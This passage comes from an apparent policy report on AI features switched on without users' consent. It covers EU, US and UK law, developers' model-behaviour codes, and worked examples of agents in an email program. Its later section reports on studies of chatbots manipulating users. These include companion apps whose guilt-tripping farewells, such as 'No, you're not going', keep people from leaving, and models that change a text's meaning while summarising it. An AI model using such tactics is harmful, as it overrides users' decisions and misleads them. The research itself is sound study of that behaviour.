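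By this standard, a preselected switch like the one in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up could not produce valid consent. But consent is only one of the six legal grounds the GDPR recognises for using personal data, and the mail company could choose another. It might argue that it has to read messages to provide the service its customer signed up for.

The company might also rely on "legitimate interests". It must have a lawful interest of its own, such as improving its product, and must need the data for that purpose. The customer's interests must not outweigh the company's. The company must tell her what it is doing, and she can opt out by objecting, unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

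Meta cited legitimate interests as its legal basis in 2025, when it began training its AI models on the public posts of adults in the EU. It notified users and gave them a form for objecting. A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but in May the court refused, accepting in a preliminary ruling that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. If Meta had needed consent, it could have used posts only from people who agreed.

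Private messages have extra protection. The EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids providers to monitor people's communications without the consent of the users concerned, with some exceptions. Since December 2020 it has covered web-based mail and messaging apps as well as telephone companies. In 2021 the EU had to pass a temporary exception so that these services could keep scanning for images of child abuse. A mail company that automatically summarises messages on its own servers therefore probably needs its European users' consent first. It has a better case if the user clicks a "Summarise" button, because she has then requested the summary.

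The cookie rule in *Planet49* comes from the same directive. It applies to anything a company stores on a person's device, or reads from it, that is not strictly necessary for a service she requested. The rule could cover an AI model that an update downloads to her laptop, although the court did not consider such software.

American federal law has no equivalent for most personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned in 2024 that it might be unfair or deceptive for a company to quietly change its terms to allow new uses of people's data, including AI training. An American email provider should therefore at least tell its users when it changes how it uses their messages.

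### Defaults that differ by country

Jackson found Gmail's smart features on by default in the United States and off by default in Europe and Japan. These defaults largely follow the differences in the law. Japan is outside the GDPR, but its strict rules on the secrecy of communications normally require a provider to get users' consent before examining their messages. Google may also have guessed that Europeans care more about privacy, but that would not explain the default in Japan.

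Microsoft made a similar distinction in September 2025, when it announced that it would automatically install its Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows computers that already had its office programs, except in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The Digital Markets Act applies to Windows there and restricts how the largest technology companies can use one product to promote another.

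Both companies can evidently maintain a version that leaves the feature off by default, and they do so where the law makes it risky to have it on by default. Since the feature starts switched off in Switzerland, it is hard for a company to argue that it has to start switched on elsewhere. Europeans aren't necessarily better off, though, because some of them are probably missing summaries they would like.

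### Changes to a digital service

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, is the rule that comes closest to governing incremental rollout. The directive applies to software and online services that a company supplies over a period of time. It covers free services too, if the company uses customers' data for more than providing the service. *Digital content and services*, a guide from the consumer advice centre ECC Finland, explains that the directive covers email and messaging apps but not telephone and internet subscriptions.

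A company may always make the changes it needs to keep a service as promised, such as security fixes. It can make other changes only if it meets the conditions in Article 19.

The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. Examples in the directive's preamble include adapting a service to a new technical environment or to a larger number of users. The mail company could easily write "to offer new technology" into its terms, and it is unclear how vague a valid reason can be.

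The change must not cost the consumer anything extra, so the company could not add the agent partway through a prepaid year and bill her for it. It is less clear whether the company could charge more from the next renewal, as Microsoft did, because a renewal may count as a new contract.

The company must also tell her about the change clearly and comprehensibly. A line in the release notes about "bug fixes and improvements" would not meet this requirement.

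If the change makes her access to the service, or her use of it, worse in more than a minor way, the company must also tell her reasonably in advance what will change and when, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. If she does, the company has to refund whatever she paid in advance for the remaining period and let her retrieve most of what she created or uploaded. But she can't take her address with her, so after twelve years the right to leave may not be worth much to her.

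It is often hard to say whether an AI feature makes a service worse. The preamble calls for an objective judgement, so one user's dislike is not enough. A summary that a user can scroll past is probably a minor nuisance, while an agent that sends wrong answers to her clients is clearly more than that. The scope of the rule is also debatable. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a law-journal article, lists "what is a modification" among the questions it addresses.

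Article 19 also refers to "the modification" in the singular. Twenty minor additions could together make a program much worse without any one of them giving her the right to leave. A court might treat a series of updates as one change, but the text doesn't require it to.

Finally, she has no right to end the contract if the company lets her keep the service without the modification, at no extra cost, and the service still works as promised. An off switch that removed the whole feature would probably be enough, but one that also removed older functions, as Gmail's does, might not be, because she would no longer have the service she had before. Article 19 therefore gives companies a reason to build good off switches, but it does not require them to leave features off, so the mail company may turn on the summaries for everyone if it tells them.

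A member state could not easily go further than the Digital Content Directive, because the European Union fully harmonised the rules on modifications. The directive also excludes software that comes with a phone or laptop and that the device needs to work. A separate directive covers those goods, but it has no matching rule about modifications. The Digital Content Directive never became part of British law, and Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 expressly allows a company to add features as long as the product still matches its description.

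### How a company may ask

Other rules govern the screens where people accept or refuse a feature. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the European Commission that existing laws such as the DSA already dealt with the problem.

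However, Article 25 does not cover most products with AI features. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 applies only to online platforms (services that publish their users' material) and excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Instagram is a platform, but word processors and mail programs are not.

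The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits every company that sells to consumers from using misleading or aggressive practices. A regulator has to show that a practice is likely to affect a "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that this term has come to cover a decision to keep using a service, as well as a purchase, and that the Commission now wants to write this into the law. Hiding a feature's off switch so that people keep using it could therefore be unfair even if the feature is free.

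Under California's privacy law, "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". Accepting broad terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count as consent either. The state's regulations require symmetry between the options, much as Strahilevitz proposed. In one of their examples, a request to sell someone's data fails because it offers only "Yes" and "Ask me later", with no way to decline. After a person opts out of the sale of her data, the company must wait at least 12 months before asking her to reconsider.

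A misleading request doesn't give the mail company valid consent, but companies in California need consent for relatively few things. They can usually use an adult's data after telling her about it, though she can opt out of certain uses, such as its sale.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every company with an online interface, including the mail company, and set fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

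It would also ban ten designs in all circumstances. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists nagging pop-ups and pre-ticked add-ons among them. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. These bans could apply to a company that keeps inviting people to try an assistant they have declined. They may not cover a free feature that an update switches on, since "add-ons" probably means paid extras.

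The proposal treats agents more strictly. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. When she first uses it, she must expressly choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none, and she can change her choice at any time. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and get her confirmation, whatever she chose.

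Article 26 would thus require an active choice, which no current rule requires for the mail company's agent. But the article covers only contracts. The company might have to ask the translator before its agent accepted a paid booking for her, but the article would not require it to ask before the agent turned down a sales pitch or wrote to her child's school.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), includes a timetable under which the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

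### Subscriptions and market power

Subscription rules protect people from payments they did not agree to. Britain's new rules, due in spring 2027, will require companies to send reminders before payments and let people cancel easily. People will also have 14 days to change their minds when they sign up, when a free trial becomes a paid plan, and when a contract renews for a year or more. A subscriber who noticed a higher price only after her annual plan had renewed could still leave within those 14 days. If a company added an AI feature without changing the price, these rules would not require it to ask subscribers or tell them.

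In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers to explain recurring charges clearly, get express informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop them. The FTC adopted a broader "click to cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required analysis of the rule's effects. The FTC still enforces the older law, and Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case about Prime subscriptions. California also requires 7 to 30 days' notice of a price change, which would help a subscriber whose plan became more expensive because of AI.

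The proposed Digital Fairness Act would prevent a free trial from turning into a paid plan unless the consumer expressly confirmed, at the end of the trial, that she wanted to pay. Busch welcomes this rule but notes that it covers only free trials, so a company could avoid it by charging one euro for the trial.

Competition law can improve people's alternatives. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software. This is a British legal label for companies with entrenched power in a digital market. The regulator is concerned that Microsoft makes it too difficult for customers to switch (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products, and the status could lead to rules on bundles, compatibility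 and choice (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*).

The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a decision. The status would not by itself change anybody's software, because the CMA would still have to write the rules. Those rules would mainly help the organisations that buy the software, and employees would still depend on what their employer chose.

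### Would a duty to ask only produce more banners?

A common objection to consent rules is that they produce pop-ups and very little choice. European law requires websites to ask about tracking, and people mostly click through the banners without reading them. If every program also had to ask about every AI feature, people would presumably treat those questions the same way. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, expects the proposed off switch for addictive features such as endless scrolling to become another silly cookie banner, with people having to choose settings on each website or app.

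Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights group, replies that companies turned cookie consent into an obstacle course, and that people's frustration then became an argument against the law. The pop-ups that Nouwens and colleagues examined support the first point. But even honest banners take time to read, and forty a day would still be a nuisance.

A company can comply with a consent rule without interrupting anyone by leaving a feature off and listing it in the settings. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat in the European Parliament, wants addictive features to be off by default so that users do not have to switch them off themselves. The Commission considered requiring this but decided against it, partly because of the effect on business models and on people's experience of the services. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% favoured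 opt-in, though people who answer such consultations tend to have strong views.

The EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen defends the off switch by saying that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks that count consecutive days of language practice. This is the argument from discovery again, and it is reasonable for a streak or a summary but much less persuasive for an agent that can commit someone to an appointment before she has heard of it.

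The law can also limit how often companies ask. California's 12-month wait does this, and the Digital Markets Act lets the largest companies repeat certain requests for consent only once a year. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that websites wait at least six months after a refusal, and that browsers be able to send a person's answer automatically. A similar automatic answer for AI features would let her refuse once for all her programs. A duty to ask need not produce many prompts if the law sets such limits and requires companies to ask only about features that act in her name or use her data in a new way.

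### Features that need no agreement

Suppose a company adds a button to its free word processor that rewrites a paragraph when someone clicks it. The company uses no data before the click, charges nothing and shows no misleading screen. Neither EU nor US law requires it to ask users before adding the button. In the EU, it has to tell users clearly about the change and have a reason for it in the contract. In the United States, it probably doesn't have to do either.

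This gap is mostly sensible, since such a button is much like a font menu. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from a federation of European consumer groups, suggests making "fairness by design and by default" part of a company's professional duties. A regulator could then object to a bad default without requiring the company to ask users about every default.

The gap is more worrying when a feature acts on the user's behalf. According to Legal 500, an American appeals court in August 2026 considered Amazon's attempt to keep a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity out of its store. The court decided, on the evidence so far, that under federal computer-fraud law a shopper who instructs the agent is the one entering Amazon's systems. That reasoning depends on the user having given instructions. If an update turns on an agent in someone's mailbox, she has given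 none, and the ruling does not settle whether she has to honour the appointments it makes.

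## How a model should act when the user never chose it

The AI model behind a feature usually can't tell whether the user wanted the feature. When the invented mail program summarises a thread, the operator's software sends its instructions and the emails to the model, which returns a summary. The customer may have turned on summaries herself, or an update may have turned them on. She may have opened an assistant by accidentally pressing the space bar, as people can in Notion, or her employer may have enabled the feature for the whole office. The model can receive identical text in all these cases.

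How the model uses that text still matters to her. It can draft a reply or send one, and it can answer plainly or evasively when she asks how to get rid of it. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document about how they want their models to behave.

### Three developers' rules

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page draft from September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that it is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. It covers only the MAI models, which Microsoft develops itself. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the draft ranks the code first, the operator's policies second and the user's preferences third. If a mail company tells the model to offer suggested replies and a customer would rather have none, the mail company's policy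 comes first.

Some ranking of this kind is hard to avoid. A bank that builds an assistant to answer questions about accounts doesn't want it to write poems on request, and few companies would build on a model that dropped their instructions at the first objection. But Hennis points out that the ranking governs only the model's behaviour and doesn't change duties under law and contract. A mail company that misled its customers couldn't defend itself by saying that its instructions outranked their wishes.

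Other clauses in the draft apply directly to an agent. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping point, and the model may not continue past it or start again without renewed authorisation. If the customer gives the agent an afternoon to clear her backlog, it can't carry on the next morning by itself. That clause would protect her very little if the mail company could renew the authorisation for her through an update. Lasting operations should also be visible before they run, so a standing rule to archive every newsletter should appear on her screen before it takes effect.

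By default, the draft also gives no authority to the content of files, web pages or other software's output, so the sender of an email can't authorise the agent to do anything. An email that ends "please confirm by return" is a request to the customer, and the agent needs a reason from her or the operator before answering it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI has put the document in the public domain and updates it continuously, according to Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*. An earlier version put OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds the product, then the user's, which is much the same order as in Microsoft's draft. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* quotes OpenAI saying that this version emphasised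 "user and developer control". User control and developer control are usually compatible, but they conflict when a developer wants to promote a feature and the user wants to be left alone.

Anthropic wrote *Claude's constitution* primarily for Claude. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude, having learned from human writing, to reason with human concepts. Such words can apply to situations that nobody thought to list, but two readers may disagree about what wisdom requires when a summary appears that the user didn't ask for. A rule that an agent needs permission to start again after a stopping point covers fewer situations, but it is easier to check whether the agent followed it.

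A model can use a ranking of instructions to decide which to follow when two conflict. But if nobody asked a person whether she wanted an AI feature, she has usually given no instruction, so nothing conflicts with the operator's instruction and the model follows it, even if she would have objected at once. To protect her, the model also needs some limit on what it does for people who haven't given any instruction.

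All three companies acknowledge in some way that a model may not behave as its document intends. Microsoft describes its draft as a north star rather than a guarantee, and Hennis reports that the company does not yet use it in training. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and promises to be open about where it falls short. OpenAI has begun to test how closely its models follow the Model Spec, according to Maginative.

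### Five questions before acting

The approach below is this report's own synthesis, not a summary of the three documents. It consists of five questions about any action a model is about to take for a person who may not have chosen to use the model.

A user's request covers the steps it plainly needs and little else. If she asks the model to shorten a letter, it should do so without changing her argument. If she has asked for nothing, the operator's instruction to summarise a thread can justify a summary, but not a task list with reminders in her calendar.

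Only the user sees a summary, but a message to a client reaches someone who didn't choose the feature either and who will assume the user wrote it. If the user reads a draft and presses "Send", the message is hers, whoever drafted it. If the agent sends a message she hasn't read, the agent should tell the client that an assistant wrote it.

Before acting, the model should consider whether the user would notice the action in time to undo it. An "undo" button may not help her in practice. An agent that archives an email can restore it in a second, but the user first has to notice that it is gone, and by then the deadline in it may have passed.

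Asking the user whether she wants the feature takes a few seconds of her time, and more if the question interrupts her work. Each question also makes her a little less likely to read the next one properly. Sometimes the model can't ask, because the feature runs in the background and the model can only return a summary or nothing.

If a user has already declined an AI feature, the model should not bring it up again until she does. It shouldn't weigh her refusal against the time the feature could save her, because it could then override her whenever the saving looked large enough. The decision is hers even if she is wrong to refuse and loses an hour a year.

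### The same email in four situations

Suppose a client writes to propose a meeting on Thursday at three, and the customer's calendar is free. What the agent should do depends on whether the customer consented, gave an unclear sign of consent, refused or was never asked.

If she has told the agent to confirm meetings with clients whenever she is free, she has consented, so it should confirm this one and tell her that it has. Asking again would defeat the purpose of the instruction. But her consent covers only confirming client meetings, so if the same email also asks for a 10% discount, the agent should confirm the time and leave the discount to her.

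If a user only pressed "Got it" on the banner that announced the agent, her consent is unclear. When a client is waiting for her answer, the agent should draft a confirmation but let her decide whether to send it, because she can't easily take it back. If she sends it unchanged, that shows she wanted this reply, but not that she wants the agent to send the next one by itself.

If she has refused the agent, it should do nothing and leave the client's email in her inbox, as any mail program would. It should not prepare a draft in case she changes her mind, because she would then have to read and delete a draft she didn't want.

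If an update switched the agent on overnight without anyone asking her, she hasn't refused it, but she hasn't shown any sign of agreeing to it either. The agent should leave the email alone and not reply to the client. If it has a way to tell her, it can say once that it is able to confirm meetings and will stay inactive unless she wants it. An employee whose company enabled the agent is in the same position.

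The agent should be more reluctant to draft a reply for her than for the woman who pressed "Got it". Drafting a reply is a reasonable guess at what someone wants when they have shown at least some interest. Without that interest, a mailbox full of drafts would be another feature she hadn't asked for.

One person can be in several of these positions at once. She may have accepted summaries in March, refused suggested replies in September and never heard of the agent. The model therefore has to consider her consent to each feature separately, unless she has used a master switch.

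### When to ask and when to leave it alone

A careful model would exhaust its users if it asked a question every time it was in doubt. A rough calculation shows that asking is often the wrong response, and that doing nothing can be better.

Let p be the chance that she doesn't want an action, b the minutes it saves her if she does, h the minutes she loses if she doesn't, and q the minutes a question takes her. If the agent acts without asking, she can expect to gain (1 − p)b − ph. If it asks first and she answers correctly, she can expect to gain (1 − p)b − q. If it leaves the email alone, she gains and loses nothing. The table uses made-up numbers, with p at 0.1 and q at half a minute.

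| Action | Saves (b) | Loses if unwanted (h) | Act | Ask | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a copy of a receipt | 1 | 1 | **0.8** | 0.4 | 0 |
| Confirm a meeting | 3 | 60 | −3.3 | **2.2** | 0 |
| Turn down a sales pitch | 0.5 | 20 | −1.55 | −0.05 | **0** |

The agent should file the receipt and ask about the meeting. It should leave the sales pitch alone, because a mistake could offend a real client and the time saved is too small to justify even asking about it.

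These figures assume that she reads the question, but the experiment with coding agents suggested that people read less carefully as requests pile up. If she clicks "yes" without reading half the time, asking about the meeting loses her another 3 minutes on average. That turns a gain of 2.2 minutes into a loss of 0.8, so the agent should leave that email alone too.

The calculation measures only her time and leaves out what the client loses, so it can't replace her permission. If nobody has asked her about the agent, it must not send messages in her name just because she would probably save a few minutes. The calculation is most useful once she has accepted the agent in general and the model has to work out how often to consult her.

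### A summary nobody requested

The mail program's simplest feature is the summary above a long thread. The operator instructs the model to summarise each thread in no more than 60 words, and the customer has said nothing.

The model should write the summary even though the user never requested one. Only she will see it, she can skip it, and the model can't ask whether she wants it because the program is built to receive a summary, not hold a conversation. If the model declined because she hadn't requested one, the product would look broken to people who like summaries, and she would see an odd blank space. The operator decides whether summaries are on by default.

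The model should still write the shortest summary that tells her what she needs to know, even if that takes fewer than the 60 words allowed. If her children's school has sent six emails about a trip, "The trip is now on 14 May, and the school needs the form by Friday" is enough. The model should not fill in the form, advise her to answer today or mention that the agent could handle the school's emails in future.

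A summary can also do harm that she can't undo by hiding it. If the model writes "next Friday" when the school meant this Friday, she may miss the deadline without opening the thread. The model should repeat dates as the school wrote them, and if the details are in an attachment it hasn't received, it should tell her to open the attachment. She didn't choose to rely on a summary, so she may not know what it tends to get wrong.

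If a user has turned summaries off and a bug makes the program request one anyway, the model will probably write it, because the text it receives doesn't include her refusal. In that case, the mistake is the operator's. If the instructions do include her setting, the model should return nothing.

### "Stop suggesting replies"

Now suppose she types "stop suggesting replies" into the assistant's text box. She doesn't say whether she means on this thread or everywhere, or for how long. A model could ask her, but that would interrupt her again just after she asked it to leave her alone.

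The model should read her request in its ordinary sense, as covering all suggested replies from now on. If that reading is too broad, she misses a few suggestions and can ask for them back, whereas too narrow a reading makes her refuse again and may lead her to conclude that refusing doesn't work. The model should leave the summaries on, since she didn't mention them.

If the operator has given the model a way to change the setting, the model should change it and tell the user in one sentence that it has done so and where to reverse it. Asking "Are you sure?" would serve no purpose, because she has asked for the change, it affects nobody else and she can undo it.

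Often the model can't change the setting that puts suggested replies under a user's emails. If she asks it to stop suggesting replies, it should stop offering them in the conversation, admit that it can't turn off the ones under her emails, and tell her where the switch is. It must not answer "Done, I won't suggest replies any more" if another part of the program will suggest one under the next email. She would reasonably believe that she had declined the feature, stop looking for the switch, and blame an update when the suggestions came back.

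The model may not remember the request either. Many products start each conversation with only the text the program supplies, so a refusal lasts only if the operator stores it and sends it again the next time. If a model promises to remember without evidence that the operator does this, the promise may not be kept.

A week later she may write, "Can you help me answer this one?" The model should help, because she has asked. But it should treat this as a request for one reply and leave her setting as it is.

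### An instruction to keep promoting the agent

In the third example, the operator's wishes conflict with the user's. The mail company instructs the model to end every answer by inviting the customer to try the agent and, if she declines, to mention a different benefit next time.

The company has a fair case. It pays for the model, it may provide the mail program for free, and a line at the bottom of an answer is easy to skip. Airlines offer people a better seat every time they book, and few people think a booking clerk should refuse to mention it. The ranking in Microsoft's draft also supports the company's case.

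This is a good argument for mentioning the agent once. If she asks how to deal with forty unanswered emails, the agent may be the most useful thing the model can suggest, and the suggestion isn't bad just because the company profits from it. The model should describe the agent accurately, including that it sends messages in her name.

The argument for following the operator's instruction is much weaker once the user has said no. An operator may decide what its product offers, but telling the model to keep pressing someone who has refused is a decision about how to treat her, and it makes the assistant pressure the person it is supposed to help. The model should answer her question and leave out the invitation to use the feature. It can still follow the operator's other instructions, such as those about tone and length.

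She could change her mind, as the company may point out, but she knows that the agent exists and can ask about it if she does.

Even in its first invitation, the model shouldn't tell her that her inbox is at risk without the agent or present an advertisement as neutral advice. If she asks why it keeps bringing the agent up, it should say that the company asked it to, even if it keeps the exact wording of its instructions private.

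In a new conversation, the model may promote the agent again because it has no record that she refused it yesterday. As with suggested replies, only the company can prevent this, by recording the refusal and removing the instruction for people who have declined.

### "How do I turn this off?"

When a user asks how to turn the assistant off, the model should give her the steps first, whether or not she has a good reason. It should not ask why, list what she will miss or offer to adjust its tone instead.

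A developer should not train the assistant to say that it would be sorry to see a user go when she turns it off, even if this seems friendlier. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a set of guidelines for designers, warns that suggesting an AI has opinions or desires misleads people about how it works. The message would also make the user feel that she was hurting somebody by changing a setting.

After giving the steps, the model should tell her what the switch does. If the switch also stops her mail from being sorted into tabs, as Gmail's does, she needs to know before she uses it. She should also know if it leaves anything unchanged, such as a separate setting for training or her subscription price. A sentence about a narrower option may be useful too. For example, if she has just complained about suggested replies, the model can add that she could turn off only those.

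Information about consequences can become a sales pitch if it includes only the losses. A simple check is whether the model would give the same details, at the same length, to someone who asks how to turn the assistant on. This check applies Strahilevitz's symmetry principle to a conversation.

Companies often move their settings, so a model's training data may be out of date about where the switch is. If the model isn't sure, it should say so and direct the user to the company's help page. An invented menu path is worse than no answer, because the user will spend five minutes looking for it and may decide that there is no switch. The operator can easily prevent this by including the current steps in the model's instructions.

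If a user asks how to turn off an AI feature and her employer controls the setting, the model should tell her that an administrator has to change it. If the feature can't be turned off, the model should say so. If the operator has forbidden the model to discuss the subject, it should still tell her that it can't help with this here, so that she can look for the answer elsewhere. It should not pretend to misunderstand the question, because that would leave her worse off than if she had never asked.

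### What only the operator can fix

Even if the model acted well in all four examples, the customer would still not get the choice she missed. The operator decided to switch the features on, and it also decided whether to announce them, what declining would remove and how long a refusal would last. Writing short, honest summaries only makes an unwanted feature less annoying.

A well-behaved model could help a company avoid the question of consent. If the agent does nothing until the user agrees, the company can say that turning it on for everybody did no harm, and may feel less pressure to ask people before the next feature. This is a drawback, but making the model behave badly would be a poor remedy because it would harm the users.

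There is also an argument against giving the model much discretion. Its judgement about whether somebody wanted a feature will vary, so two customers with identical settings might get different treatment without knowing why. A switch does the same thing every time, and engineers can test it. The operator should therefore enforce the important limits in the program itself. For example, if the agent has no permission to send mail until the customer grants it, it can't send any even if the model misinterprets her silence. This precaution is consistent with Microsoft's draft, under which a model with access to a system should have minimum privileges.

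Under Microsoft's guidelines, the product's designers should also make clear when AI is active, what data it draws on, and when a person is activating an agent. A model can't do this reliably from inside a feature, because it may not start running until after the person needed to know.

Rules that apply to a model can also leave out the rest of the product. Hennis notes that Microsoft's code covers the MAI model built into GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but not the rest of that product, nor other developers' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. Two identical-looking buttons could therefore lead to models with different rules. The rules behind a single button could also change if the company switched suppliers, and few users would know which model had answered them.

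The operator could also tell the model how each feature came to be on, by adding a line to its instructions such as "on by default, user not asked", "user turned this on in March" or "employer turned this on". The model could then distinguish a user who chose the agent from one who has never heard of it. The model could not check the line, and a company that wanted more activity could write that everybody had agreed. But that would be a false record of a particular person's consent, which is harder to excuse than leaving the matter vague.

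## What tests and incidents show about how models treat consent

The tests below cover behaviour related to consent, such as whether a model asks before guessing, accepts a user's goodbye or leaves a pre-ticked box alone. Nobody designed them to study AI features that arrive through an update. Most of the models tested already have successors, so the date of each test matters.

### Asking before guessing

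*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that should help people keep control of their own decisions. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model scored every reply out of ten, taking off points for listed faults.

One set of messages leaves out something important that a good reply would ask for. The average score was 24%. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, while four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. These figures are average marks, not the share of replies that contained a question. For example, a model that asks about the wrong thing loses four points out of ten.

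An older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 67%. But its score dropped after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. The researchers don't know how common this is, and they did not see it in other models on other behaviours. Still, operators routinely add such instructions. The invented mail company, for example, limits its summaries to 60 words, so a good score without added instructions might not carry over to its product.

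In another set, the user asks the model to make a major decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. The average score was 39%, with Anthropic's models at 60% and xAI's at 18%. Most replies expressed hesitation but still recommended something. It is debatable whether that is a fault, since the user asked for a decision and gave reasons for wanting one. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some people prefer a useful guess to a question, and warn against treating the scores as a ranking.

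The test closest to declining an AI feature gives the user an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. The model loses marks if it steers the user towards the benefit. The average score was 42%. Anthropic's models did best overall across the six behaviours tested but worst on this one, with 25%. A translator who would rather lose an hour a year than let AI touch her letters also puts something ahead of convenience, and a model that kept mentioning the hour would be making the same mistake. However, her preference is much less strange than a love of palindromes, so models may respect it more readily.

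People don't agree on how to mark these replies either. When 468 people assessed 900 of them, a typical person's agreement with the others was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. The marking model's agreement with the average of their marks was 0.58.

### Replies that steer people

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, now outdated, with 660 prompts. AI judges found manipulative or harmful behaviour in 48% of the conversations, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The prompts were meant to provoke this behaviour, so the figures do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. They also count harmful answers that users asked for, which may be dangerous but aren't manipulative.

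The category that matters most for a mail program is "sneaking", where a model changes the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. It occurred in 79% of the conversations designed to provoke it. A person who never asked for summaries may have little reason to compare them with the originals.

Saying goodbye to a chatbot is a small way of declining to continue. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six apps that offer chatbots as friends or partners respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then send a farewell, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, made no such attempts. It also runs on a large language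 model, so developers can evidently build a companion that doesn't try to keep users from leaving.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do without meaning harm. At least a quarter of the replies on those five apps used other tactics. Some of those replies used the language of physical restraint, such as "No, you're not going".

In an experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who got an ordinary farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages, compared with 0.93 for those whose chatbot claimed to exist only for them and 3.6 for those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about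 three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. One wrote, "Are you threatening me?" A company that measured engagement by counting messages would include these people's messages in its total.

A mail assistant doesn't pretend to be the user's friend, but if it responded to a user's "no thanks" by hinting at a benefit it hadn't mentioned yet, it would be using the tactic that worked best here.

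People often fail to notice when a chatbot steers them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people a manipulative and a neutral reply in each of 11 scenarios. Participants readily spotted false authority, commercial bias and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery and excessive length, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. Some people recognised a manipulative reply and preferred it anyway because it was comforting or convenient. Manipulation is probably harder to notice in real use, where people have no neutral reply to compare with.

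Live conversations gave a similar result. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at set points. Participants could flag anything suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message. Without warnings, people followed 72% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. When a separate program warned people of manipulation as it happened, they followed 54%, although they flagged no more messages than the others. Requiring a written response to each warning had no clear benefit. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

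Labels may be less effective than warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them to sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. Many users will therefore never think to ask a chatbot why it keeps suggesting something, so an honest answer to that question is weak protection.

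### Help that nobody asked for

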